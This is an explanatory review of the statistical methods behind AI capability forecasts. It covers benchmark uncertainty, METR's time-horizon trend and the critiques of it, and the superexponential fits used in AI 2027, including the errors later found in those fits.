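Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals that start by treating all success rates as equally likely contained the true rate about as often as stated at every test size. The paper recommends either. For five successes in five tries, the Bayesian interval runs from 54% to 99.6%. When questions came in groups, only a Bayesian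 model that included the grouping was reliable at all sizes.

The disagreement with Miller is narrower than the title suggests, since his formulas assume many questions. For 100 right answers out of 200, the Wilson interval and the usual interval both run from 43% to 57%. They differ most near 0% and 100%, where the early and late points of a capability curve lie. For 2 right answers out of 100, the usual interval extends below zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.5% to 7%. The first point of a trend on a logarithmic scale could therefore be off by a large factor.

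### Benchmarks that separate models

A precise benchmark score is of little use if all models score nearly the same. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst scores among models trained with similar compute, divided by the models' average score. Its noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few checkpoints (versions saved during training), divided by the average of those scores. This noise takes little compute to measure, and across benchmarks it closely tracked the variation in scores between training seeds.

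The researchers tested whether ranking 25 text collections by the scores of small models trained on them gave the same order as using models with about a billion parameters. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often the rankings agreed, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither signal nor noise did so alone. When the researchers forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, errors tended to be larger on noisier benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.65. They argue that a forecast error smaller than the noise in the target score must be partly luck.

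More questions did not always help. Sixteen of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher ratio of signal to noise than the whole exam and ranked the text collections more reliably. Replacing the usual score with the loss on the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length, brought a larger improvement. On MBPP, a programming test, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 and the forecast error fell from 23.6% to 1.0%, although the 1.0% is the error in forecasting the loss, not the pass rate. On SQuAD, a reading test, the same change raised the forecast error from 7.6% to 27.8%.

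### From single scores to a trend

Ordinary least squares gives every score equal weight. If some scores are more precise, the usual remedy is to weight each by 1/s², where s is its standard error. A score from 1,000 questions then counts five times as much as one from 200. That is too much if the models' true abilities also scatter around the trend. If that scatter has a standard deviation of 5 points, the right weight is 1/(5² + s²), and for scores near 50% the longer test counts only about 1.4 times as much.

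A score near 3% is more precise than one near 50% in percentage points but less precise in logits, because the standard error of a logit is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), which grows as p approaches 0 or 1. A logit fit that weights scores only by test noise should give a score of 50% almost nine times the weight of a score of 3%.

Weighting assumes that the errors are independent, but the choice of questions on a test affects the scores of all the models that take it. If ten models each have a standard error of 3.5 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of their scores has a standard error of 2.6 points, not the 1.1 that independence would give. The residuals do not reveal this shared error because it moves all the points together. If it moves them equally, it shifts the fitted line up or down without changing its slope.

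Flawed tasks lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the weak model would have failed most of them anyway. If 10% of tasks are impossible and the rest are unaffected, a model that should score 50% gets 45% and one that should score 90% gets 81%, so the measured slope between them is 10% too low. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working at a command line. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking, so a stable ranking does not guarantee a correct slope.

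Flawed tasks and leaked answers both distort the trend in SWE-bench Verified scores, and the distortion is hard to correct. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those tasks, scores would level off near 84%, and the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. But a later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce some task descriptions or solutions from memory. If newer models have seen more of the test, leaks make the trend steeper while flawed tasks flatten it, so the two errors partly cancel by an unknown amount.

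Random errors in the horizontal variable flatten the fitted trend line, while random errors in the scores scatter the points without changing the slope on average. Release dates are nearly exact, but training compute is often estimated by outsiders, and the human task times behind METR's measurements are also noisy. If the variable's true values have variance V and independent errors add variance U, its measured values have variance V + U, but their covariance with the score is unchanged. With many models, the fitted slope is therefore the true slope times V/(V + U).

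If compute varies between models with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and estimates of it are typically off by half an order (a factor of about three), the fitted slope is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the true slope. A true gain of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute then appears as 8. Using models that span a wider range of compute reduces this bias, but adding more models with equally poor estimates does not.

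### Why record scores are too high

Many charts show only the models that set a new record. A model is more likely to set one if it was lucky, so record scores overstate ability on average. For equally able models with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 3.5 points, the expected excess of the best score is:

| Number of models | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
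| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 4.1 points |
| 20 | 6.6 points |

If the models take the same test and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess for five models falls to 2.9 points, because the error they share doesn't affect which one scores highest.

The slope stays correct if the excess is the same at every date, for instance if each record is the best of five close rivals on equally noisy tests. If the number of rivals grows from two to twenty over four years, the rising excess adds more than a point a year to the trend. If testers start averaging repeated runs, the excess shrinks and the measured trend is too slow. A model that beats all others by 15 points would have won without a lucky score, so its score has almost no excess.

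Records can also create a trend where there is none. If five equally able models come out one after another, the expected record rises by 2.0 points with the second model, then by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5 points with the next three. That looks like slowing progress.

Rerunning the winning model removes the part of the excess that came from lucky answers. In Bjarnason's data, the best of ten identical runs of one agent scored 26.4%, while the average was 23.9%. Developers could publish only their best run, but Epoch AI found that most developers' published scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, closely matched its own reruns. Rerunning the same questions does not show whether the choice of questions favored the model. A forecaster can avoid selecting for luck by choosing models by something other than the scores to be fitted, such as training compute or results on another benchmark.

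## The time-horizon trend of March 2025

METR combined tasks that take people anywhere from a second to more than a day, which gave it a longer series than a single benchmark usually yields. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) summarize each model's results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model's fitted success rate on it is 50%. They found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

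The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a person needs for the task, not how long a model can work unsupervised. A model that succeeds usually finishes much faster.

### Tasks and human timings

The 170 tasks came from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data files, inferring the rules from examples |
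| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a program that finetunes a language model run faster |

METR wrote the one-step SWAA questions for this project because GPT-3 failed every task in the other two sets. GPT-2 couldn't run in METR's scaffold, so METR assigned it zeros on those two sets.

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the HCAST tasks, and recorded their screens to time them. Its own staff timed the SWAA questions. People made over 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. METR estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks for which it had no usable timing, and set every RE-Bench task at eight hours, the time people were given.

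These lengths are probably too short for the hardest tasks. Contractors earned bonuses for finishing quickly and could give up on a task that was going badly, and METR counted only successful attempts. When METR applied its method to the contractors, who were paid for up to eight hours per task, their 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours. METR considers that figure artificially low because many of the failures resulted from how it paid them.

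### From passes and failures to a horizon

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a graded score, the pass mark was roughly human performance. METR then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each model has its own fitted values of h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

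The formula is easier to read as odds: p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. An 80% success rate is odds of 4 to 1, and 15 minutes is about a quarter of 59, so β is almost exactly 1. The model's curve therefore gives a success rate of 94% on four-minute tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks.

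METR adapted the method from item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. METR used the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the models' results. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which is mostly true across the whole set. The logarithm of human time accounts for 83% of the variance in average success rates.

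METR groups tasks that are variants of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes, into families. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### The trend line and its interval

The last step is to fit an ordinary least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. The fit uses 11 frontier models, although the paper's introduction counts 13. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope, which gives 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249). The R² varies with the exact data and method but is at least 0.96. Using 80% horizons, which are about five times shorter, gives a doubling time of 213 days. A revised version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, adds newer models, including OpenAI's o3 with a horizon of 110 minutes, and gives 207 days (interval 166 to 240).

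The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap. METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task. It refits every model's logistic curve and the trend line to the resampled data and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. Resampling whole families accounts for correlated results on similar tasks, as clustered standard errors do.

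The slope is more certain than any single horizon, because the models share much of the error from the choice of tasks. However, this bootstrap keeps the same 11 models throughout, so the interval of 171 to 249 days leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models.

A high R² is weak support for the choice of curve when a series rises steadily. The poor fits of a straight line in ordinary hours and a hyperbola are more informative. Kwa and colleagues chose not to try curves with more parameters because they expected them to overfit the 11 points.

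The first years of the trend depend entirely on the SWAA questions. As a check, METR left them out and fitted only models released from 2023 on. This gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the 212 days for the full trend, though a line through so few models has wide error bars. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, and there was a separate dispute about whether that faster trend was real.

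### The forecast for one-month tasks

METR chose one month of work, or 167 working hours, as the horizon to forecast. Reaching it from a one-hour horizon takes log₂(167), or about 7.4, doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, that is 52 months from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or mid-2029. If each takes four months, it is 30 months, or August 2027. The table shows how the wait depends on the starting horizon and the doubling time.

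| Horizon at the start | Doublings to 167 hours | Months, doubling every 4 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10.7 | 43 | 75 |
| 30 minutes | 8.4 | 34 | 59 |
| 1 hour | 7.4 | 30 | 52 |
| 2 hours | 6.4 | 26 | 45 |

At a seven-month doubling time, a twofold error in the horizon moves the date by only seven months. Even a tenfold error moves it by 23 months, in line with the two years given in METR's summary of the paper. An error in the doubling time matters more because it applies to every remaining doubling. If the true doubling time were 14 months, the wait from one hour would grow by more than four years.

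The paper's central estimate is late 2029, slightly later than the simple calculation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet lies above the trend line. Its 80% interval runs from late 2028 to early 2031. To compute this interval, METR resampled the models as well as the tasks and attempts, varied the weighting and other settings of the fit, and added random noise to the human times. The revised version moves the central estimate to mid-2029 and the start of the interval to mid-2028. It gives the end of the interval as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another.

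Neither interval allows for a future change in the growth rate, or for differences between the test and real work. Kwa and colleagues say these two account for most of their uncertainty. A change in the growth rate could move the date by more than the width of the original interval. Fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models, for example, brings the date forward by about two and a half years.

METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear scoring or an environment that changes while the model works. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 and none had more than 8, whereas METR estimates that writing a good research paper has 9 to 15. Each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. But success rates on messier and cleaner tasks improved at similar speeds, so messiness may affect the level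 of the time horizon more than its growth. METR didn't test whether that holds for much messier tasks.

The level of the trend also depends on who is timed on the tasks. On a few real issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

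During 2025 the horizon of the best models rose from about one hour to more than four. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by the user shash42, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long. Many of the HCAST tasks in about that range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and their topics were public. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even without meaning to, since developers want these skills anyway. With so few tasks, solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

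The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, so a 50% horizon of 59 minutes looks too short. The estimate is this low because the model failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity contests. A two-parameter logistic curve can't fit a drop from 60% to zero, so these failures lowered the whole curve, putting the fitted success rate at about 40% for tasks of one to two hours.

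Six failures are weak evidence. Suppose the model either always solves or always fails a given task, and the six tasks are independent. With a horizon of 59 minutes and β equal to 1, the model should solve about 26% of tasks near three hours, and it has about a 17% chance of failing all six. With a horizon of two hours, it should solve about 41% and has about a 4% chance of failing all six. The failures favor the shorter horizon but don't rule out the longer one. They are even weaker evidence if one weakness in cybersecurity caused most of them.

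### Private tasks only

Another worry is that some tasks or their solutions were online, where models might have seen them in training. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, abstractapplic (2025) reran the analysis using only the HCAST tasks that METR had classified as fully private, which moved the projected date for one-month tasks to mid-2039.

Most of this delay arose because the filter also unintentionally removed the SWAA questions, which METR had never published. Without them, no model from before 2023 had solved any of the remaining questions, so those models dropped out, leaving two years of data instead of six. With SWAA restored, abstractapplic's date became mid-2030.

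In a reply under the post, Thomas Kwa reported his own results for the 32 fully private tasks. Without SWAA and RE-Bench, the 2024–2025 trend gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to mid-2047. In some bootstrap samples, horizons shrank over time. Kwa estimated that the error in the slope had grown about sevenfold. Using 32 tasks instead of 170 multiplies the error by √(170/32), or about 2.3, and using a third of the date range multiplies it by another 3, because the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the dates.

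An interval of 21 years doesn't show whether leaked tasks inflated the trend. With SWAA included, the private tasks gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, which suggests that leaks did not cause the result, though the error bars were again large. METR had also found very wide intervals before it wrote SWAA. Megan Kinniment, a co-author, described an early version that used only HCAST and models released within six months of one another. When it was extrapolated by just 12 months, the 95% interval for the time horizon ran from 30 minutes to two years.

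The same post questions the human completion times. Its author had written one HCAST task, and METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR had based its estimate largely on the hours a tester reported, and both the tester and the author earned more if the number was higher. Yet removing all the tasks with estimated times hardly changed the forecast, possibly because most of them were so hard that every model failed them.

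### Which errors change the slope

Kwa answered the wider criticism in January 2026, in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note published by METR (2026). He agrees that the horizon estimates for individual models were never precise. Their error bars had typically been a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. But he stands by the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months, and the extrapolation to one-month tasks in about 2030.

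Kwa's argument is that the horizons span several orders of magnitude. Going from GPT-2's horizon of about two seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes takes 10.8 doublings, or one every 6.7 months over the 72 months between the two releases. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were two hours, the doubling time would be 6.1 months. Kwa adds that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. Using the two end points alone, the doubling time would be 5.6 months in the first case and 7.1 in the second. That difference is not trivial, but the nine models in between reduce it.

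The same reasoning supports the critics when the period is short. Going from one hour to four takes only two doublings, so a factor-of-two error at either end is half the rise. METR's data could therefore establish the six-year trend reasonably well but provide little information about the pace in 2025. One commenter on shash42's post similarly complained that forecasters need the recent trend because the industry has changed so much.

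Errors that vary with task length can distort the slope more than errors that affect all tasks equally. METR's comparison with SWE-bench Verified illustrates this. That benchmark includes human estimates of how long each fix should take, which METR used to compute horizons for six models.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
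| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the time horizon grew 6-fold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified, where it doubled about every 70 days. METR suspects that SWE-bench Verified's time estimates for easy fixes were too low because they assumed an engineer who already knew the code. METR's contractors needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four fixes rated at under 15 minutes, but two fixes rated at one to four hours took them two to three hours. Underestimating the time for easy tasks lowers the weak models' horizons and makes the trend too steep.

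METR's main data could contain a milder version of this error. The SWAA timer ran only while people read and answered the question, but HCAST times also included reading instructions and working out how to submit, which took a quarter to three quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. If that doubled all the HCAST times relative to SWAA, it would add one doubling to the 10.8 and make the measured doubling time about a tenth too short, which is tolerable over six years. In the January note, Kwa passes on a more serious concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

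METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now uses a larger task suite, and METR (2026) describes a correction to the fitting method that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

### Does the conversion create the exponential?

shash42 also argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic fit. The post takes each model's overall accuracy, ignores which tasks it solved, assumes a β of 0.7 for every model, and recovers nearly the same trend.

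A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 16 hours, which is 15.8 doublings, and a model solves only the tasks shorter than its horizon. Its accuracy is then the share of those doublings below its horizon. Each doubling of the horizon adds 100/15.8, or 6.3 percentage points, anywhere on the scale. If accuracy rises by 6.3 points every seven months, the horizon therefore doubles every seven months. The logistic curve replaces the sharp cutoff between success and failure with a gradual one, but its midpoint stays in the same place.

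Real scores follow much the same pattern. According to another comment on the post, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The simplified case predicts ratios of 1.7 and 2.7. The commenter observes that the same results could look like a disappointing year on a chart of accuracy.

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the exponential trend isn't due to the logistic curve, since a crude straight-line fit to success rates also produced one. Another reader estimated horizons from nearby tasks only, without assuming an overall curve, and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The employee said the trend is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly in log time and raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate.

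The first of these is METR's design choice, but the second is a finding. If scores had stalled for a year or jumped by 30 points, the horizons would have stalled or jumped too, so the conversion does not make progress regular. It expresses a steady gain in score as constant percentage growth in hours. Whether that is the right description depends on whether human time is a good scale for capability.

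Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the scale on METR's later suite of 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. Difficulty for the models barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

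They also estimated each model's ability by item response theory, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. This is good evidence that the steady rise is not produced by the conversion to hours. But the ability score is abstract and has no natural unit in which its growth could be called exponential. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis, argues more broadly that no existing measure guarantees that one more unit always means the same improvement in capability.

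One METR author defends the logarithmic scale by arguing that complex tasks are made of simpler ones. A shopping trip, for example, consists of driving to the store, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity combines several tasks from the level below, the time a human needs grows exponentially with each level, so models that move up the levels at a steady rate show exponential growth when measured in hours. The author does not expect a model with twice the horizon to be twice as useful. A person would have to step in half as often, but each problem would take longer to sort out, so work on tasks much longer than the horizon might go only about 1.2 times as fast.

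## Fits that predict faster-than-exponential growth, 2025

On METR's straight line, the time horizon always takes the same amount of time to double. Some forecasters took the faster doubling among 2024 models as a sign that the doubling time was shrinking, a pattern called superexponential growth. Several of their curves reach an infinite horizon on a specific date.

### A hyperbola through the time horizons

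Soon after METR measured GPT-5, the LessWrong user Valentin2026 fitted one such curve in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* (2025):

H = A/(t₁ − t)^q.

H is the time horizon, t₁ is the date on which it becomes infinite, and A and q are constants. Each doubling of H multiplies the time left until t₁ by 2^(−1/q). Each doubling therefore takes 50% less time than the one before if q is 1, 29% less if q is 2, and 21% less if q is 3.

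The idea came from physics, where some quantities diverge as a power law near a critical point. World population also followed the curve with q = 1 until about 1960. The post reported that on the METR data, the q = 1 curve had a third of the exponential's mean squared error, and that the error kept falling as q rose to 40. Valentin2026 still limited q to 3, partly because exponents in physics are usually close to 1, and partly because it assumed that a model able to do month-long tasks would be at most a few months away from doing tasks of any length.

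| q | Date of infinite horizon | Time since the one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The first three dates have passed without a model that can do software tasks of any length.

The result for q = 40 was a sign that something was wrong. With q = 40, each doubling takes only 1.7% less time than the last, so the curve is almost exponential. It could hardly be the best fit to the data if an exponential fitted badly.

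### Errors in hours and errors in logarithms

Another user, gjm, found the cause in the code that Valentin2026 had published. The code fitted the hyperbola to the horizons in hours but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the squared errors of both in hours. This favored the hyperbola, because an exponential fitted to logarithms does not minimize the error in hours. gjm then fitted each curve both to the hours and to their logarithms.

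| Curve | Fitted to | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | Hours | 0.2088 |
| Exponential | Logarithms | 1.2915 |
| Exponential | Hours | 0.1067 |
| Hyperbola | Logarithms | about 6.9 |

The exponential's error had been six times the hyperbola's, but when gjm fitted both curves to hours, it was about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fit better when both curves were fitted to logarithms. With q fixed, each curve has two adjustable numbers, so neither has an advantage from extra flexibility.

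The scale matters this much because the horizons range from seconds to hours. Suppose a curve gives 20 seconds for a model whose horizon is 2 seconds, and 2.2 hours for a model whose horizon is 2 hours. The first value is too high by a factor of ten and the second by 10%. The second squared error is 1,600 times the first when horizons are measured in hours, but the first is almost 600 times the second when they are measured in logarithms.

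Least squares works best on a scale where random errors are about the same size for every point. METR's error bars, typically a factor of two each way, are roughly equal on a log scale. Fitting in hours gives nearly all the weight to the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain. gjm's exponential fitted in hours doubles every 4.5 months, while METR's fit to logarithms doubles about every seven months. The choice of scale also affects forecasts of a slowdown, since *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted its sigmoid by minimizing squared errors on the raw horizons.

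Valentin2026 checked the code, agreed, and added a notice to the post saying that the idea had no experimental confirmation so far. The correction removed the evidence for a hyperbola but did not establish that growth was exponential. gjm also tried a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, and an S-shaped curve. Both seemed to fit the existing data about as well as the exponential, but the double exponential predicted much faster growth afterwards and the S-shaped curve much slower.

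### Shrinking doubling times in the AI 2027 model

A superexponential forecast had already reached a much larger audience in April 2025, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading AI company in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. A supporting document forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. By this definition, the company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

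In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They chose 4.5 months after weighing three of METR's figures: about 7 months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. METR suspected that the SWE-bench figure was too fast.

Eli Lifland gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave 45% to exponential growth and 10% to growth in which doublings take longer over time. Nikola Jurkovic's probabilities for the same three cases were 40%, 50% and 10%.

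In the superexponential case the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. The first n doublings together take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/(1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. If those months start in March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting value.

Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of about ten years of human work on tasks like METR's, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. The table gives the time needed to reach each target. The last row uses an absurdly low starting horizon for comparison.

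| Start and target | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

These waits leave out the rest of the model, including the assumption that AI will increasingly speed up AI research. Because of that assumption, even the cases that Lifland and Jurkovic call exponential grow faster than exponentially in calendar time.

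The shrinking doubling times follow the same kind of curve that Valentin2026 later fitted. Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last when 2^(−1/q) = 0.9, so q is about 6.6, more than twice that post's limit of 3.

With Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027, and the 80% interval ran from October 2025 to 2039. His overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside the model, had a later median of 2030. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, mainly to better account for diminishing returns to research, and its median moved to February 2029.

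### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model. The blogger objected that a curve can't sensibly describe progress if it reaches infinity on the same date whether it starts from 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The blogger also objected that the 10% reduction in the April version had no uncertainty attached and little justification.

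In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), Lifland and his co-authors accepted the arithmetic but argued that the doubling time depends on the level of capability rather than the date. If today's horizon were much shorter, today's doubling time would be longer. By that rule, a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 35.8 doublings below 15 minutes, would have a doubling time of 4.5/0.9^35.8 months, or about 16 years.

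This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but the date of the infinite horizon still depends entirely on the current doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks, and past data can't determine the two separately. From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon doubled 10.8 times in 72 months. If the doubling time in March 2025 was 6.7 months, growth had been exponential all along and the horizon never becomes infinite. If it was 4.5 months, each doubling took about 6% less time than the last, and the horizon becomes infinite in mid-2031. If it was 3.5 months, each doubling took about 10% less time, and the date is spring 2028. The date therefore depends on the pace among the most recent models, and METR's data give only a poor estimate of that pace.

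titotal made a related point by fitting two superexponential curves with three parameters each to METR's horizons. They fitted almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other predicted a horizon of a few months for that year. Lifland and his co-authors agreed that many different lines fit the data. They replied that decisions depend on such forecasts anyway, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

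Running the model backwards exposed an error. The model multiplies the speed of research by a factor that rises from about 1.1 in early 2025 to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. When titotal extended this factor into the past, it fell below 1, which would mean the AI tools of 2022 slowed research down. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code used the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the amounts above 1 (0.1 and 7.5) and add 1 back, which gives 1.9.

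Fixing this error alone moved the median later by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better, though according to the reply much of that agreement was luck. Together with the May revisions, the fix moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. This shift of more than two years came from correcting a bug and revising some debatable modeling choices, without any new measurement of an AI model.

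The critique also covered the model's second method, which starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a logistic curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of about 2.0, well above their estimate of 1.5 for the best humans. titotal objected that the scores couldn't support any particular ceiling, and that the simulation used the forecasters' own date ranges instead of the fitted dates. The reply defended using judgement in both places but agreed that the RE-Bench step had served little purpose, and the next model left it out.

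### Why the horizon might become infinite

The best argument for superexponential growth doesn't depend on the recent data. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people. An AI system that was better than people at tasks of every length would succeed at any task people can do, so it would have no finite 50% or 80% horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system can be built with a finite amount of computing and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

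One objection is that the success rate might keep falling with task length even for a system that beats people at every length. The horizon would then be finite, though perhaps enormous. Lifland answers with a thought experiment about human programmers running at 100 times normal speed, who could make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary programmer needs for one. If the attempts are independent, each has a 2% chance of success, and the programmers can recognize a correct result, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The 80% horizon is then infinite as long as the chance of success per attempt stays near 2% or above at every length. On very long projects, the attempts might not be independent and the programmers might not recognize a correct result, but the example shows that falling success rates for ordinary people don't rule out an infinite horizon.

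The argument does not establish when growth must speed up, because the horizon could double at a constant rate until shortly before such a system exists. Lifland expects an earlier and more gradual change, because long projects rely heavily on the same few skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, while going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes more specialized knowledge that differs from task to task. He thinks the effect becomes substantial for tasks that take people weeks or months, and concedes that the model's formula makes growth speed up too early.

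Nguyen and Fithian found that the step from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks was much harder for models than the step from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks. This is evidence against assuming that every doubling of task length from 15 minutes upwards is easier than the one before, though it doesn't contradict Lifland's expectation about month-long projects.

The AI Futures Project's next model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), kept the shrinking doublings, with a central estimate that each doubling needs 8% less progress than the last. Progress here means growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. The model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

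The new model forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning a system so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for an infinite horizon. But he points out that there is little data for estimating how fast the doubling time shrinks, and that changing this parameter alone moves the forecast arrival anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

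### The forecasts' record through 2026

AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% when the scenario appeared. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the best actual score as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted gain.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, was more favorable. It reported a score of 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September and called the forecast remarkably close. But it also reported 80% for Opus 4.1, so the two assessments probably used results from different test set-ups.

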